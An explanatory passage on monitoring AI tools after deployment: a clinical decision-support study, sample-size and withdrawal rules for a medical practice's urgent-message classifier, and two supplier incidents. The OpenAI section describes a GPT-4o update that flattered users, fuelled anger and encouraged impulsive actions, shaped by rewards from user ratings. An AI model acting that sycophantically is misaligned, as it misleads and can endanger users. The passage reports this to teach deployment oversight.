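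Staff who watched clinicians at work found one cause: advice often arrived too late because the tool had slowed as more people used it at once. Engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds. Penda also had respected colleagues coach the clinicians and showed each clinician how they compared with others. The share of visits that ended with a red alert then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

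The effect on care grew as well. The group with the tool had 4.3% fewer treatment errors in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and 12.7% fewer in the main period. A clinic that installs the same software without the coaching might get results closer to those of the first month.

A measure like the share of red alerts is useful only if it is related to the quality of care. For diagnosis, doctors found errors in 46.2% of visits that ended with a red alert and 20.5% of those that ended with a green mark. For the choice of tests and scans, the error rates were 29.4% and 30.7%, so fewer red alerts in that category would not indicate better care. Clinicians who know their score may also learn to write notes that make the alert go away.

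With only three nurses, the medical practice can't reliably compare those who have the flags with those who don't. It could instead turn the flags on or off at random each week and measure how long urgent messages wait for a reply.

### How many live messages to check

After release, the practice needs to know whether recall is still about 0.90. The nurses have to check messages that the classifier didn't flag, because those contain all the misses. They should also judge each message without seeing the classifier's label, since it might influence them.

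The number of urgent messages they need depends on the drop the practice wants to detect. Call the old recall p₀ and the lower recall p₁. For a one-sided test, an approximate formula is:

n = [ (a × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

Here a is 1.645, which limits the chance of a false alarm to about 5%, and b is 0.842, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. For a fall from 0.90 to 0.80:

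n = [ (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1 ]² ≈ 69

If 2% of messages are urgent, nurses have to check about 3,450 random messages (69/0.02) to find 69 urgent ones. Detecting a fall to 0.85 would take about 253 urgent messages, or 12,650 messages in total. These figures assume that the messages are independent, so nurses would need to check more if several came from the same patient.

The practice could raise the alarm if the classifier misses 12 or more of the 69. An exact calculation gives a 4% chance of an alarm if recall is still 0.90 and a 75% chance if it has fallen to 0.80. The formula gave 80% instead of 75% because it ignores that misses come in whole numbers. If the practice repeats the test seven times a year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − 0.96^7, or about 25%.

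Checking may add little work if the nurses eventually read every message, but at 500 messages a week, each test takes about seven weeks. During that time, a classifier with a recall of 0.80 would miss about 14 urgent messages instead of 7.

Two faster checks can help. One is to count the flags. If the practice normally gets about 21 a week, a week with 10 or fewer should happen by chance less than 1% of the time. A count that low is a reason to look more closely, because the classifier may have become worse, although there may also just be fewer urgent messages.

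The other check is to run the same labelled messages through the classifier every day. Because the messages don't change, any difference beyond the model's normal variation must come from the software. This check can't detect a change in what patients write. If performance on the fixed messages is stable but recall on live ones falls, what patients write has probably changed.

### When to withdraw the model

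The practice should decide before release what would make it withdraw the classifier. Once staff depend on a tool, it is easy to explain away bad results as chance. Its rules might look like this:

| What the practice observes | What it does |
|---|---|
| 12 or more misses among 69 urgent messages | Turns the flags off and reads messages in order of arrival |
| One missed message that led to serious harm | Turns the flags off until someone has reviewed the case |
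| 10 or fewer flags in a week | Has a nurse check all of that week's messages within a day |
| Clearly more misses than usual on the fixed messages | Asks the supplier what has changed and turns the flags off until it knows |

A single missed message is weak evidence about recall, since even a classifier that works as expected misses 10% of urgent messages. But the review might show that the classifier misses every message about a particular symptom, and the practice would not want to wait for 11 more cases. Turning the flags off also makes urgent messages wait in the queue with the others. The practice has to keep the old process working, and nurses need to remember how to manage without the flags.

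### An update that testers liked

A supplier may also change the model after the practice has tested it, and a bad update can pass many kinds of tests, as one did at OpenAI in April 2025. The company released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

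OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before the release. The model generally did well on prepared test sets. OpenAI also checked it for dangerous behaviour, mainly the kind of harm that a malicious user might cause. In an A/B test, which compares two versions, a small number of users seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI chose to trust the positive results from users over the testers' doubts.

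The A/B test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers. Training for the update had also included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them, so the test was likely to favour the behaviour that caused the problem. A larger A/B test would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the model. The medical practice could make the same mistake if it judged its classifier by asking nurses whether they were satisfied, as the health workers in Nigeria were.

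OpenAI also thinks that several changes may have caused the problem in combination, even though each looked beneficial on its own. It had tested many adjustments separately before merging them into a single model. A supplier can't conclude that an update is safe just because each part passed a test.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI therefore caught the problem fairly quickly through monitoring, but only after the update had reached everyone. It has since said that it will block releases over problems like this even when A/B tests look good, and will sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

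OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. An organisation whose staff used ChatGPT would therefore have had no reason to retest it. A deployer can ask its supplier to give notice of changes and keep the old version available for a while.

If the supplier makes both versions available, comparing them takes much less work than testing the new one from scratch. The practice can run the new version silently beside the old one and have nurses check only the messages on which the two disagree. If they disagree on 60 of 3,000 messages, nurses need to label only those 60 to find out which version caught more urgent messages in that sample and which raised more false alarms. The comparison doesn't find urgent messages that both versions miss, so the practice still needs its regular check of recall.

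### Faults that came and went

Sometimes the service gets worse even though the supplier has not released a new model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the computer systems that run its Claude models.

- From 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic made it worse, and during the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.
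- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made the models produce tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.
- Also in late August, new code for choosing the next token exposed a hidden fault in other software. Sometimes the most probable token disappeared from consideration. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

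Anthropic checked Claude with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and normally released changes to a small group first. These tests did not detect the drop in quality that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so an average benchmark score may hardly change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults had different symptoms and affected different platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause.

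Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It fixed the routing fault on 4 September, but the fix took two weeks to reach every platform. OpenAI had recognised its problem within days, probably because the update affected everyone at once.

A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is also too small for the practice's own monitoring to detect. There is a 57% chance that none of the 69 urgent messages would be affected. Even if the classifier missed every affected message, recall would fall only from 0.90 to about 0.89. If 16% of requests were affected and the classifier missed all of them, recall would fall to about 0.76. The test with 69 messages would probably detect a drop that large if the drop lasted seven weeks, but the worst of the problem might be over within days.

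The faults were also spread unevenly among users, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server during this period. If a practice used such a model to talk with patients, one patient could get several bad answers in a row while most others noticed nothing.

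Anthropic responded by developing tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one and by adding a check for unexpected characters. It also plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers. The company still asks users to report problems because their descriptions helped it isolate the faults.

A deployer therefore cannot rely on a model's version name alone to show that the service is unchanged. The routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, but never more than 0.18% on Amazon's service. The practice should also record the time of every complaint from a nurse, so that the supplier can compare the complaints with its own list of changes.
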